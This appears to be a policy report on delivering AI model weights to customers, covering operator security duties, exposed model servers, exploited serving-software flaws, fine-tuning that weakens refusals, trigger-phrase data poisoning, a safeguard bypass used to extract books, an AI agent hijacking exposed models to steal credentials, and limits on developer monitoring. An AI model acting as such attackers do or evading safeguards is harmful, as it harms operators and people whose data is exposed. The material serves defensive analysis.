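A customer can't freely modify a model that is sealed against copying. To retrain the model using a method of its own, the customer has to run its own program on the weights, and a program that can read the weights can also write them to a disk. The developer could review each program first, but the customer would then need permission for every experiment. Merging the model with another one, or compressing it to run on cheaper equipment, raises the same problem. Letting the customer study the model's internals is also risky for the developer, because someone who sees enough of the inputs and outputs of a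 simple layer can calculate its weights.

The developer can offer limited fine-tuning on the sealed machine. The customer supplies examples, the approved software trains on them, and the changed weights stay encrypted. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers have weakened models' safeguards through hosted fine-tuning services too, so the developer would have to decide whether the software should check the examples before training. If the machine also keeps the customer's data private, nobody at the developer can inspect the examples.

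## What must a customer be able to do to run a delivered model safely?

After delivery, the customer must take on eight jobs that the developer or its cloud provider mostly does under hosted access. Some are ordinary computer security, but others need people who understand how AI models fail. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM in the Middle*, a review of threats and defences, that a system built on a language model has the weaknesses of ordinary software plus several of its own.

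| Job | What the operator does | What happens if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure hosting | Keeps the model's servers off the public internet and apart from other systems | Strangers find the model, use it and perhaps copy it |
| Access control | Decides who may use the model and who may open its files | Former employees and thieves with old passwords can still get in |
| Filters | Blocks dangerous requests and answers | Only the model's own refusals stand in the way |
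| Monitoring | Looks for misuse, intruders and strange behaviour by the model | Misuse or theft goes on for months |
| Patching | Installs fixes for the software and corrected versions of the model | Attackers use flaws that are already public |
| Testing after each change | Repeats safety tests when the model, software or settings change | A harmless-looking change weakens refusals and nobody notices |
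| Incident response | Shuts the model down if necessary, investigates and tells the developer | The damage spreads and the evidence disappears |
| Retirement | Finds and destroys every copy once the model is out of use | Forgotten copies stay on backups and old machines |

A customer can hire a contractor for any of these jobs, but the contractor's staff may then have access to the weights. An air-gapped network makes secure hosting easier, but patching is harder because someone has to carry in every update.

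### Equipment and staff

A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each has about 1,000 gigabytes of weights. If the customer runs it on accelerators (specialised AI chips) with 192 gigabytes of memory each, they need at least six, because five have only 960 gigabytes in total.

Six accelerators leave 152 gigabytes for working memory, most of which stores intermediate results for the text the model is processing. In a common design, each layer has several parallel parts called heads, and the model stores two sets of numbers per head for every token:

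working memory per token = 2 × layers × heads stored × numbers per head × bytes per number

With 60 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number (invented but realistic figures), each token's keys and values take up about 246 kilobytes of memory. A 100,000-token patient file would take up about 25 gigabytes, so six accelerators could process only six such files at once, while a server with eight could process 21.

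The customer also needs spare capacity for safety work. Without a second set of accelerators, it has to interrupt the service to test a patch or a retrained model before staff rely on it.

A customer may find it harder to hire staff than to get chips. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch around the clock takes more than four full-time staff, before allowing for holidays and illness. A smaller team can cover nights on call if whoever answers the phone has the authority to switch the model off.

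### Model servers left open to the internet

Many people who run their own models fail at the first two jobs. Much of the evidence concerns Ollama, a free program for running downloadable models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it is on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet, and it requires no password. This mistake is easy to make. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Ollama's own example for Docker, a popular tool for packaging software, makes the server reachable from outside, and that Docker's traffic bypasses a common Linux firewall.

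Researchers find these servers by searching the internet for machines that respond like model servers. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for 15 programs. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services, including 155,423 running Ollama. The total overstates the number of model servers because it also includes chat interfaces and programmers' notebooks. The researchers then sent requests to a sample of each type and found that many allowed access to sensitive functions without a login.

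SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, recorded 175,108 Ollama servers over 293 days. More than a third appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. On 48% of the servers, the model could call other software, so a stranger who reaches one may be able to run code or open files, for example, as well as ask questions.

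Other counts vary widely. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports 12,269 servers without a password, while Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers are on the internet. A scan that lasts months includes machines that are online for a day, and some scans count servers without checking what a stranger can do on them. The trend is also uncertain. According to insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, the same search found 1,139 Ollama servers in September 2025 and more than 25,000 in April 2026, but part of the rise came from better indexing.

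On 10 November 2026, the security company Rapid7 read the lists of installed models on 7,675 open Ollama servers. On 4,209 of them (55%), it found signs of intruders, such as models loaded from unfamiliar addresses. Cornelißen notes that some of these traces dated from June. The owners of those servers had apparently not checked their lists of models in five months.

Attackers find new servers quickly. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that the fraud-detection company Vectoral put online in late October. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and the decoys received 426,832 requests in four weeks. About three quarters of the requests only gathered information, such as which models were installed. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports on an AI agent that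 goes further, taking over exposed models and using them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

These scans are little evidence of how often a bank or hospital would make the same mistakes, because most of the servers ran small models that anyone can download, and many were on home internet connections. But about a third of those in the SentinelLABS scan were in the data centres of the largest cloud companies, so renting space from a professional host doesn't solve the problem. LeakIX also found that outsiders could sometimes copy a customised model's weights, which would leak the developer's property if the model had been privately delivered.

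Setting a password may not be enough either, so an operator has to test every way of reaching the model. In November 2026, Chaudary tested vLLM, a free serving program that many businesses use, with its password protection switched on (*Self-Hosted LLM for Sensitive Data*, 2026). The main address for chat requests rejected requests without the password, but another address accepted them. Chaudary closed the gap by putting a second program in front of vLLM that passed on only approved types of request.

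### Flaws in serving software

Serving software loads the weights and answers requests, so a flaw in it can expose the weights, users' prompts and other systems on the same network. Operators now have very little time to react after someone publicly discloses one.

LMDeploy is a free program for serving models, including ones that read images. When a user gave it the web address of a picture, it fetched whatever was there without checking whether the address belonged to the operator's private network. GitHub published a warning on its main advisory page on 21 April 2026. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that an attacker first targeted the security company's vulnerable online decoy 12 hours and 31 minutes later. In eight minutes, the attacker used the image function to look for cloud passwords and databases behind the server.

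Nobody had published attack code. Sysdig believes the warning contained enough detail to build an attack, and that AI models make this faster. A less visible warning had appeared on the project's page three days earlier, so the attacker may have had more than 12 hours to prepare.

A flaw can become public before a fix is available. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) examined the software packages that language model projects rely on. Maintainers fixed 69% of flaws before disclosure and 28% afterwards, and had not fixed 3%. The median delay for flaws fixed after disclosure was 25 days, and 15 days for critical ones. An operator therefore needs a way to protect the server without a patch, such as disconnecting it or switching off the affected function. Blocking unnecessary outgoing connections in advance also limits what an attacker can do.

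Sometimes a fix exists but operators don't know they need it. In February 2026 a Cyera researcher reported a flaw in Ollama that let anyone who could reach a server read parts of its memory, which might contain other users' prompts. According to the timeline in Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*, Ollama shared a fix on 25 February. The next day, the researcher warned that releasing the fix without calling it a security update would leave operators exposed. The official public record of the flaw appeared on 1 May, 65 days after the fix. An operator who installed only updates labelled as urgent could have missed the fix.

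The same flaw can also appear in several programs. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces unsafe code that programmers had copied between projects, sometimes line for line. The code let attackers run commands on a server by sending it a specially made message. Meta fixed its version in October 2024, but vLLM and Nvidia didn't fix theirs until May 2025. When Oligo Security wrote its account, one Microsoft research program was still vulnerable and the fix in SGLang, another widely used serving program, was incomplete. A competent operator should read warnings about similar programs as well as the ones it runs.

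Slow patching has a cost that an operator can estimate. If flaws don't overlap, then:

days exposed per year = serious flaws per year × average days before the operator patches or isolates the server

Suppose the software has six serious flaws in a year. An operator who installs updates once a month leaves each flaw open for about 15 days on average, or about 90 days a year in total. One who installs each update within a day is exposed for at most six days a year. Many organisations appear to be closer to the slow operator. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys found nearly 114,000 internet-facing copies of n8n, a program that connects AI to other software. About 77,000 were versions with a recently disclosed critical flaw, although Censys did not establish whether attackers could exploit it on each one.

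### Why an old copy becomes riskier

Tse and colleagues point out that a correction to the weights helps only the customers who install it. Publishing it can put the others at greater risk, because attackers can study it to learn what is wrong with the old version. New ways to get past refusals also keep appearing. The developer can update its hosted filters in response, but that doesn't update the filters around an old copy.

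Customers who have modified a model have a particular reason to fall behind on updates. If the developer sends corrected weights, they must repeat their fine-tuning and test the result again. Software updates can require similar work. The vLLM project dealt with its copy of the ShadowMQ flaw by moving users to a new engine, the central part of the program. A customer whose model relied on the old engine would have needed engineers to make that change.

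As downloadable models catch up, a thief gains less from stealing an old copy, but the patient records or bank accounts that copy can reach are still as valuable. The customer should therefore know on the day of delivery how long fixes will continue, and plan to replace or retire the copy when they stop.

### Safeguards lost by accident

A customer can weaken a model's refusals without trying to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* by fine-tuning two models on ordinary collections of instructions and answers, with no harmful examples added, then giving them 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the researchers counted the answers that scored 5.

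| Model | Training examples | Most harmful answers before | Most harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 33.8% |

Both models are old, and newer ones may keep their refusals better. The damage was also smaller than the damage from deliberately harmful training. Still, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on discharge summaries has no reason to suspect that the model's answers about poisons have changed, and tests of its medical writing wouldn't reveal the change.

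Training on harmless data can also bring back knowledge that the developer tried to remove. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples reversed the effects of leading unlearning methods, so a customer could do this within hours of receiving the model.

The evidence on compression is more reassuring. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) tested three leading models of the time with five compression methods, on measures that included fairness, privacy and resistance to misleading inputs. Rounding the weights to 4 bits largely preserved the original model's results. Rounding to 3 bits made them significantly worse, as did deleting half of the weights (pruning). Ordinary performance tests did not reveal all of the damage. Compression is routine, and 4-bit formats made up 72% of all the formats observed in the SentinelLABS scan.

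The customer must be able to run the same safety tests before and after every change and compare the results. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest after material changes to the training data, the training method, the model's design or the tools the model can use. A customer can adopt that list and add changes to compression, filters and serving software. The developer has to supply its safety tests, or at least its test results, so that the customer has something to compare its own results with.

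### Official guidance and a test before delivery

The most relevant official advice is *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency published in April 2024 with other US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organisations that use their own premises or a private cloud to run AI systems built by someone else.

The agencies advise operators to ask the developer for a threat model, which describes who might attack the system and how. They recommend isolating the system from the rest of the network, checking that nobody has altered the model files, and protecting the weights with special hardware where possible. They also recommend strong logins for administrators, records of the system's inputs and outputs, and security testing by outside experts. When the model version changes, the operator should evaluate the system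 fully before putting it back into use. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026), an academic paper, similarly recommends keeping model servers reachable only from their own machine where possible and requiring a login for any remote access.

The guidance mostly describes good practice without setting pass marks, so a customer could agree with all of it and still be unable to follow it. A developer can turn the guidance into a practical test. The customer would first run a downloadable model of similar size for a month or two, using the equipment and staff planned for the delivered model. An independent assessor would then set one task for each job.

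| Job | Task | Suggested pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Secure hosting | Search for the customer's model servers from outside, including rented and trial machines | None accepts a request without a login |
| Access control | Try every address on the server without a key, and try the account of someone who has left | Every attempt fails |
| Filters | Send prohibited requests through each application that uses the model | Results match those the developer agreed in advance |
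| Monitoring | Imitate a misuser, and copy a large dummy file off the server | Staff notice both within an hour |
| Patching | Announce an imaginary critical flaw on a Friday night, with no patch available | Staff isolate the server within four hours |
| Testing after each change | Supply several altered models, one with weakened refusals | Staff identify the weakened one before anyone uses it |
| Incident response | Stage a suspected theft of the weights | Staff stop the service, save the evidence and reach the developer the same day |
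| Retirement | Ask for the destruction of the practice model | The assessor finds no copy, including on backups |

The pass marks are suggestions. The four-hour limit leaves a margin below the 12.5 hours in the LMDeploy case, and a developer should shorten it as attacks get faster. For an air-gapped network, the assessor would inspect the network's connections instead of running the outside search, and would measure how long a patch takes to arrive and be approved.

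A customer that fails one task may need only a contractor or better software, while one that fails several should stay with hosted access or a sealed machine that the supplier runs. Staff leave and equipment changes, so the developer should repeat the test, perhaps every year, and can use an addendum to require this. Passing would show that the customer can run the model, but not that the customer's purposes are acceptable or that its building could withstand a foreign intelligence service.

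### Customers who defend their networks better

Some customers will say they are better at security than the developer, and a few will be right. A weapons laboratory with a closed network avoids nearly all the attacks in these scans, because outsiders can't send its server anything. Its staff know what normal traffic looks like on their own network, while a shared service has to accept requests from millions of strangers. Shared services also have their own weaknesses. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for the credentials that customers use to reach hosted models.

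Running a model locally can improve a customer's defences. Tse and colleagues note that security teams can use models on their own machines to look for flaws and respond to attacks, without depending on a few closed providers. A team responding to a break-in may not want to send details of its network to an outside company, and a hosted model may refuse to analyse the attacker's code.

However, skill at network defence covers only some of the eight jobs. A team that excels at keeping intruders out may never have tested whether fine-tuning weakened a model's refusals, or looked for an authorised user asking about pathogens. It also can't see attacks on other customers, though the developer could partly make up for this by sending it regular warnings and updated filters. A customer with a strong security team should find most of the test easy, and the tasks on filters and altered models would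 show whether it also needs to hire people who understand AI.

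## What do documentation and training data add, and what do they expose?

Several of the operator's eight jobs depend on information that isn't in the weights, such as the developer's test results and filter settings. Good documentation supplies most of this. Training data helps with fewer jobs, mainly explaining the model's mistakes and building a successor. A developer often has no right to pass it on.

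### What the documentation should cover

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into an AI system, under the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, current to 27 July 2026. These companies can include a hospital that builds a system for its own use. The documentation must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and let them meet their own duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which cover only part of what an operator needs.

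| What the customer needs | Why | On the Annex XII list? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, software versions, input and output formats | To run the model correctly | Yes |
| Licence and acceptable use policy | To know what it may do with the model | Yes |
| Type, origin and filtering of the training data | To judge likely gaps and legal risks | Yes, as a description |
| Safety tests, with scoring rules and earlier results | To check whether a change has done harm | No |
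| Known faults and ways around refusals | To test filters and warn staff | No |
| Design and settings of the hosted filters | To rebuild system-level safeguards | No |
| Training code and fine-tuning settings | To repeat or correct the developer's work | No |

Article 53 requires providers to record how they tested the model and what they found, but they have to give that record only to regulators who ask for it, not to customers. A customer could argue that understanding a model's limitations requires the test results, and the developer could reply that the Act protects trade secrets and confidential business information. A customer who needs the last four items should have the contract list them.

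The Act exempts open-source models whose weights are public, unless they pose "systemic risks", its term for the dangers of the most capable models. A private delivery doesn't qualify for that exemption, so a paying customer in the EU may have a firmer right to documents than someone who downloads a free model. Developers that sign the European Commission's voluntary code of practice, *Codice di condotta per luso dellIA per finalita generali* (2025), also commit to keeping their documentation up to date. The contract should settle whether those updates continue for an old version the customer still runs.

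### How safety documents can help an attacker

The documents an operator most needs for testing are also the most useful to an attacker. A full test report may include the prompts that got past the model's refusals and the score at which a filter blocks a request. An attacker who has the report can skip the search for weaknesses, and one who also has a copy of the filter can try different wordings in private until one passes. Developers often use the same model and filters for many customers, so one customer's leak can expose the others and the hosted service.

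Keeping jailbreak prompts secret does less to protect the customer's own copy, because anyone with access to its weights can usually remove the refusals by fine-tuning. The prompts mainly threaten systems whose weights the attacker can't access. A developer can therefore be more open about an old model whose filters are no longer in use than about a model closely related to its current hosted product.

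In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent checks on AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many safety and security details are "legitimately confidential". They suggest, among other remedies, showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. A model delivery can limit access in a similar way. Everyone who runs the model gets the operating manual and the success rate of each type of attack, which is enough to tell whether a change has made the model more vulnerable to them. A few named people can also read the attack prompts and filter settings, on a machine that doesn't allow copying.

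The developer should also hold back some test questions for an assessor to use on visits. If the customer's engineers train the model on those questions, even by accident, a good score is no longer reliable.

### What the training data allows

Suppose a hospital's model recommends an outdated dose of a drug. The weights contain no record of where the model learned it. With the training data, engineers can search for the wording and may find that old guidelines outnumber new ones. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its own fully open models, matches phrases in an answer to identical text among trillions of training tokens, usually within seconds. A match shows that the phrase was in the training data, but not that the matching document caused the answer. To establish the cause, engineers would have to retrain the model without the document or estimate its influence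 statistically, which is less reliable.

The training data can also help a customer correct bias. The customer can find biased answers by testing the model, but the data may explain them. For example, if nearly all the descriptions of a skin disease in the data concern pale skin, the customer knows to add descriptions of it on darker skin.

Planted data is harder to find. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 training documents with a hidden trigger phrase were enough to make models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, produce gibberish when the phrase appeared in a prompt. These documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, so a customer with the whole dataset would be unlikely to notice them by browsing. The data becomes much more useful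 once somebody has a lead, such as news that criminals had taken over a particular website.

Retraining from scratch takes more than data. A common rule of thumb for the amount of calculation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 4.4 million hours, so 4,000 chips would take about a month and a half. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $9 million, excluding failed runs, staff and the later training that shapes the model's behaviour. At four bytes a token, the training text would fill about 60 terabytes, more than 400 times the size of the 16-bit weights.

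Few customers would do this. A more realistic use is to mix some of the original data into later fine-tuning, which helps the model keep its existing skills. A representative sample is enough for that.

A customer who wants to leave its supplier needs the fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning changes one particular set of weights, and those changes don't carry over to a model with another architecture, but the customer can reuse the examples. A bank that has kept 50,000 labelled letters and its own test questions can fine-tune and test a rival model without any of the web pages the first developer trained on.

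### Whose data it is

"The training data" can mean at least three collections, and a customer has a much better claim to some than to others.

| Collection | Typical contents | Who can usually share it | A reasonable request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's general training data | Web pages, books, code, licensed archives | Often nobody can share all of it | A good description and answers to specific questions |
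| Data bought or made for the project | Licensed medical texts, examples written by experts | Whoever has that right under the purchase terms | The full set, with permission to use it with another supplier |
| Customer's own data | Patient records, letters, corrections by staff | Customer, within privacy law and its own contracts | Everything back, including cleaned and labelled versions |

The parties should settle the rights to project data before anyone buys it. If the developer licenses the data in its own name, the customer may pay for data it can't use after changing supplier. With the customer's own data, the raw files matter least, because the customer normally still has them. It would struggle to replace the developer's work on them, such as removing duplicates, correcting errors and labelling examples.

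### Obstacles to handing over the general data

A dataset made from web pages contains names, addresses and stories about identifiable people. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a customer that received a copy for its own purposes would need a legal basis for holding it, and would have to keep the data secure and respond to people who asked for access or deletion. A hospital that wanted the data only to trace an occasional error would still have these duties towards millions of strangers.

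Copyright is a separate problem, because permission to train on a work doesn't necessarily include permission to pass it on. EU law allows people to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has reserved the right. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) quotes the exception, which covers "reproductions" made for that purpose but doesn't mention giving the copies to someone else. A customer could instead collect the same works itself, using the developer's list of links and cleaning code, although some pages will have changed or disappeared.

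In the United States, a developer's fair use defence may not cover its customer, because courts decide whether copying is fair use partly by looking at its purpose, and the customer's purpose may differ from the developer's. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research service on material from its competitor Westlaw (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training*, 2026). *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) calls it the first US appeals court decision on AI training. The court held that copyright protected 2,243 of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, and that training a competing product on them was not fair use. A customer that planned to compete with the sources of a delivered dataset would face a similar argument. Licences that developers buy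 from publishers may also allow only the developer to use the material.

Developers have commercial reasons to refuse as well. They compete partly on how they select, mix and filter data. A complete dataset would also show rights holders what the developer had copied, which a developer facing lawsuits will not want to reveal.

Some training data is dangerous or illegal. If a developer filtered out documents about biological weapons, a customer that received the unfiltered collection could use it to undo that protection. A list of the removed documents would be nearly as dangerous, because it would direct the reader to the worst ones. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory checked LAION-5B, a public list of billions of web images that developers had used for training, and confirmed more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse. A developer that hands over a huge web collection without checking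 it could give the customer material that is illegal to possess.

### How the weights carry training data with them

A customer who receives the weights but not the dataset may still be able to recover some of the training data, because models can memorise passages and repeat them word for word. Memorisation is more common in larger models and for text that appears many times in the data.

To measure it, researchers give a model the start of a passage and calculate the chance that it continues exactly as the original does:

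chance of the exact passage = chance of token 1 × chance of token 2 × … × chance of the last token

A model has an even chance of reproducing a 50-token passage exactly only if it gives the correct tokens an average probability of about 98.6%. That would be very unlikely for ordinary prose that wasn't in its training data. Anyone with the weights can calculate these probabilities directly, while hosted services often hide them.

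*Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters had at least an even chance of reproducing each of the 50-token passages that together covered 42% of the first Harry Potter book. The researchers found far less of most other books. A model's weights can therefore contain recoverable text from some books without being a compressed library of everything the model was trained on.

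Hosted models also memorise training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text, including people's contact details. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover whole books from four hosted models. After getting around Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards, they obtained nearly word-for-word text covering 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book. They recovered 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without having to bypass safeguards. They recovered only 4% from GPT-4.1. All four models are now old, but the wide range of results suggests that a developer's choices make a large difference to how much text can be extracted.

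Before delivery, a developer can remove duplicates from the training data and test the finished model for memorised passages. It can do much less after delivery. A hosted service can block answers that match known books or contain phone numbers, but a customer who receives the weights gets those filters only if the developer includes them.

Memorisation can also expose the customer. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on patient records, the model may be able to reproduce parts of those records. The hospital should treat the new weights as confidential medical data and think carefully before sending them back to the developer for repair.

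### Whether memorised works count as copies

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. On 11 November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA. According to the translation in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the court found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed in the models" and saw no need to decide exactly how memorisation works. Under this reasoning, a model could contain a copy even if nobody can identify the weights that store it.

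Commentators disagree about what the judgment means for training in general. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reads it as applying the text and data mining exception to the preparation of training data but not to training itself. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads it as allowing training under the exception so long as the model doesn't memorise the works. The second reading is much better for developers, but to rely on it they would have to test thoroughly for memorisation. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that the court drew broad conclusions about training from selected screenshots.

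The same Munich court went further on 31 July 2026 in a case against Suno, an American company whose AI generates music. It ordered Suno to stop storing six songs as parameters in its model and to stop offering that model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty*. Conventus Law adds that the court treated offering the model as an infringement separate from the songs it produced. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which lose some detail but still contain a work.

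Neither judgment is final. In *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, Preiss and Hersey (2025) expected OpenAI to challenge the idea that a model is a copy of its training data. *GEMA v Suno AI* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026) confirmed in August that the appeal was continuing.

The High Court in London reached a different result in a case between the picture agency Getty Images and Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty's claim is especially relevant to delivery because it concerned importing a model into the UK and distributing it there. Getty argued that the weights were an "infringing copy" of its photographs, but the court rejected this because the weights had never contained or stored copies of them (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

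The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents the Munich and London rulings as opposites. They do conflict on what weights are, but the evidence also differed. The Munich court had seen the model reproduce the lyrics, while the London court was interpreting a particular phrase in a British statute. The London judge gave Getty permission to appeal, calling the point "both novel and important" in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reported that Getty was taking its argument to the Court of Appeal.

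The EU's highest court could settle the question for Germany and the rest of the EU, but its first generative AI case may not. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of news articles, and two of the four questions in the case concern training. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General whose advice doesn't bind the court, recommended in November 2026 that it decline to answer those two, according to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). One reason was that nothing showed Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. Szpunar discussed training anyway but warned that some of his views on it were provisional.

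If the Munich view prevails, a customer that keeps the weights on its own server in Germany may itself be storing copies of the songs, a problem that hosting by the developer avoids. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes that the Suno court held the provider liable, not the user, but a customer that holds the weights is more than a user. A developer that hosts its model and loses a case can replace the model in one place. If it has delivered the weights, each customer would have to replace its own copy.

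### Whether weights contain personal data

European regulators have also disagreed about whether large language models store personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that they don't, because their weights record statistical relations between pieces of words. On that view, people could exercise their privacy rights over a model's outputs but not over its weights.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a more cautious position in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It said regulators must judge each model separately. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data directly from the model or obtain such data through ordinary queries. Regulators must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

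Private delivery has a mixed effect under this test. The Board noted that a model only employees can use may need less resistance to attack than one open to everybody, which favours a closed hospital system over a public release. But employees with the weights can use extraction methods that a hosted service would block. The extraction studies also make Hamburg's argument hard to accept as a general rule, because a model that outputs someone's phone number has stored it in some usable form.

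The opinion gives customers a strong reason to ask for documentation. If a model still contains personal data, a customer that deploys it should check whether the developer built it lawfully. The customer can ask, for example, where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. A regulator may order the deletion of unlawfully used data and, in serious cases, of the model itself. A customer that can't show it made this check is in a weak position if a regulator orders deletion.

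### Options short of a full copy

Most customers who ask for the general training data have a narrower question, and the developer can often answer it without sending the data.

| Option | Trace an error | Look for bias or planted data | Retrain | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Hardly | Only broad gaps | No | Very little |
| Detailed description | Suggests likely sources | Shows the mix and the filters | No | Some trade secrets |
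| Supervised inspection | Yes | Yes, in the time allowed | No | Whatever the inspectors see |
| Escrow | After release | After release | After release, with enough computing | Another stored copy |
| Full copy | Yes | Yes | With enough computing | Everything |

Article 53 already requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, even for open-source models. In the Commission's template, they name large datasets and the most heavily scraped websites. A hospital can learn from the summary whether the developer relied on a particular medical archive, but not which edition of a guideline the model was trained on.

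A detailed description also gives the proportion of data from each source, the dates and languages covered, and how the developer filtered the data. Its accuracy depends on the developer's honesty, so the customer should test it against the model. For example, if the description lists recent French medical texts, the model should do well on questions about them.

In a supervised inspection, the customer's experts or independent auditors examine the data on the developer's machines and leave with conclusions but no files. To help trace errors, the developer could offer a search service that reports how often a phrase appears and in what kind of source. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive material with financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms. They also say that the most rigorous audits they describe, which could rule out serious deception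 by the developer, aren't yet feasible. The developer might therefore show inspectors a cleaner dataset than the one it used. It can reduce that concern by recording a hash of every file when training starts, so that inspectors can detect later substitutions.

Escrow is meant to protect a customer if the developer disappears, so it doesn't help one who needs to trace an error now. It also doesn't remove the legal obstacles, because the deposit makes another copy of other people's works and personal data, and release gives that copy to the customer. It suits project data, training code and cleaning code better than data collected from the web. Even for these, someone should load the files and run a small training job when the developer deposits them, because a missing script is easy to replace while the people who wrote it still work for the developer.

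## Who controls a model after it has been delivered?

Once a model is running on someone else's machines, the developer may still have some influence through how it trained the model, the contract terms and the supply of newer versions. The best public evidence of how much influence developers keep comes from a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the government's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025). The Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow two uses. In court, they argued about whether Anthropic could interfere with a model the military already had.

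### What Anthropic could still do

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic supplied the models to the Department or one of its main contractors, and the models ran on partner companies' platforms in classified networks.

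The Department may still have been unable to open, copy or retrain the weights, because a developer can lose control of a model to a partner or contractor without the final customer getting readable files. The case is therefore good evidence of the developer's loss of control, but little evidence of what the customer gained.

In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in San Francisco, set out what Anthropic could and couldn't do:

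| Power | Did Anthropic have it? |
|---|---|
| Read the Department's prompts | No |
| See warnings of possible misuse | No. A monitor gave prompts risk scores, but Anthropic couldn't see them |
| Step in when someone makes a harmful request | No. The monitor only kept records |
| Change or switch off a deployed model | No |
| Limit what the Department used Claude for | Only by contract |
| Decide how the next version behaves | Yes, by training it |
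| Decide when the next version goes into use | No. The Department decided, after testing it |

With the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene.

Most of these facts come from a written declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. No independent expert inspected the systems for the court, and Lin decided the case without a trial. But the government offered no evidence against this account, though it had a strong reason to contradict Ramasamy and was in a good position to check.

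### The demand for "any lawful use"

The usage policy for Claude Gov was already looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

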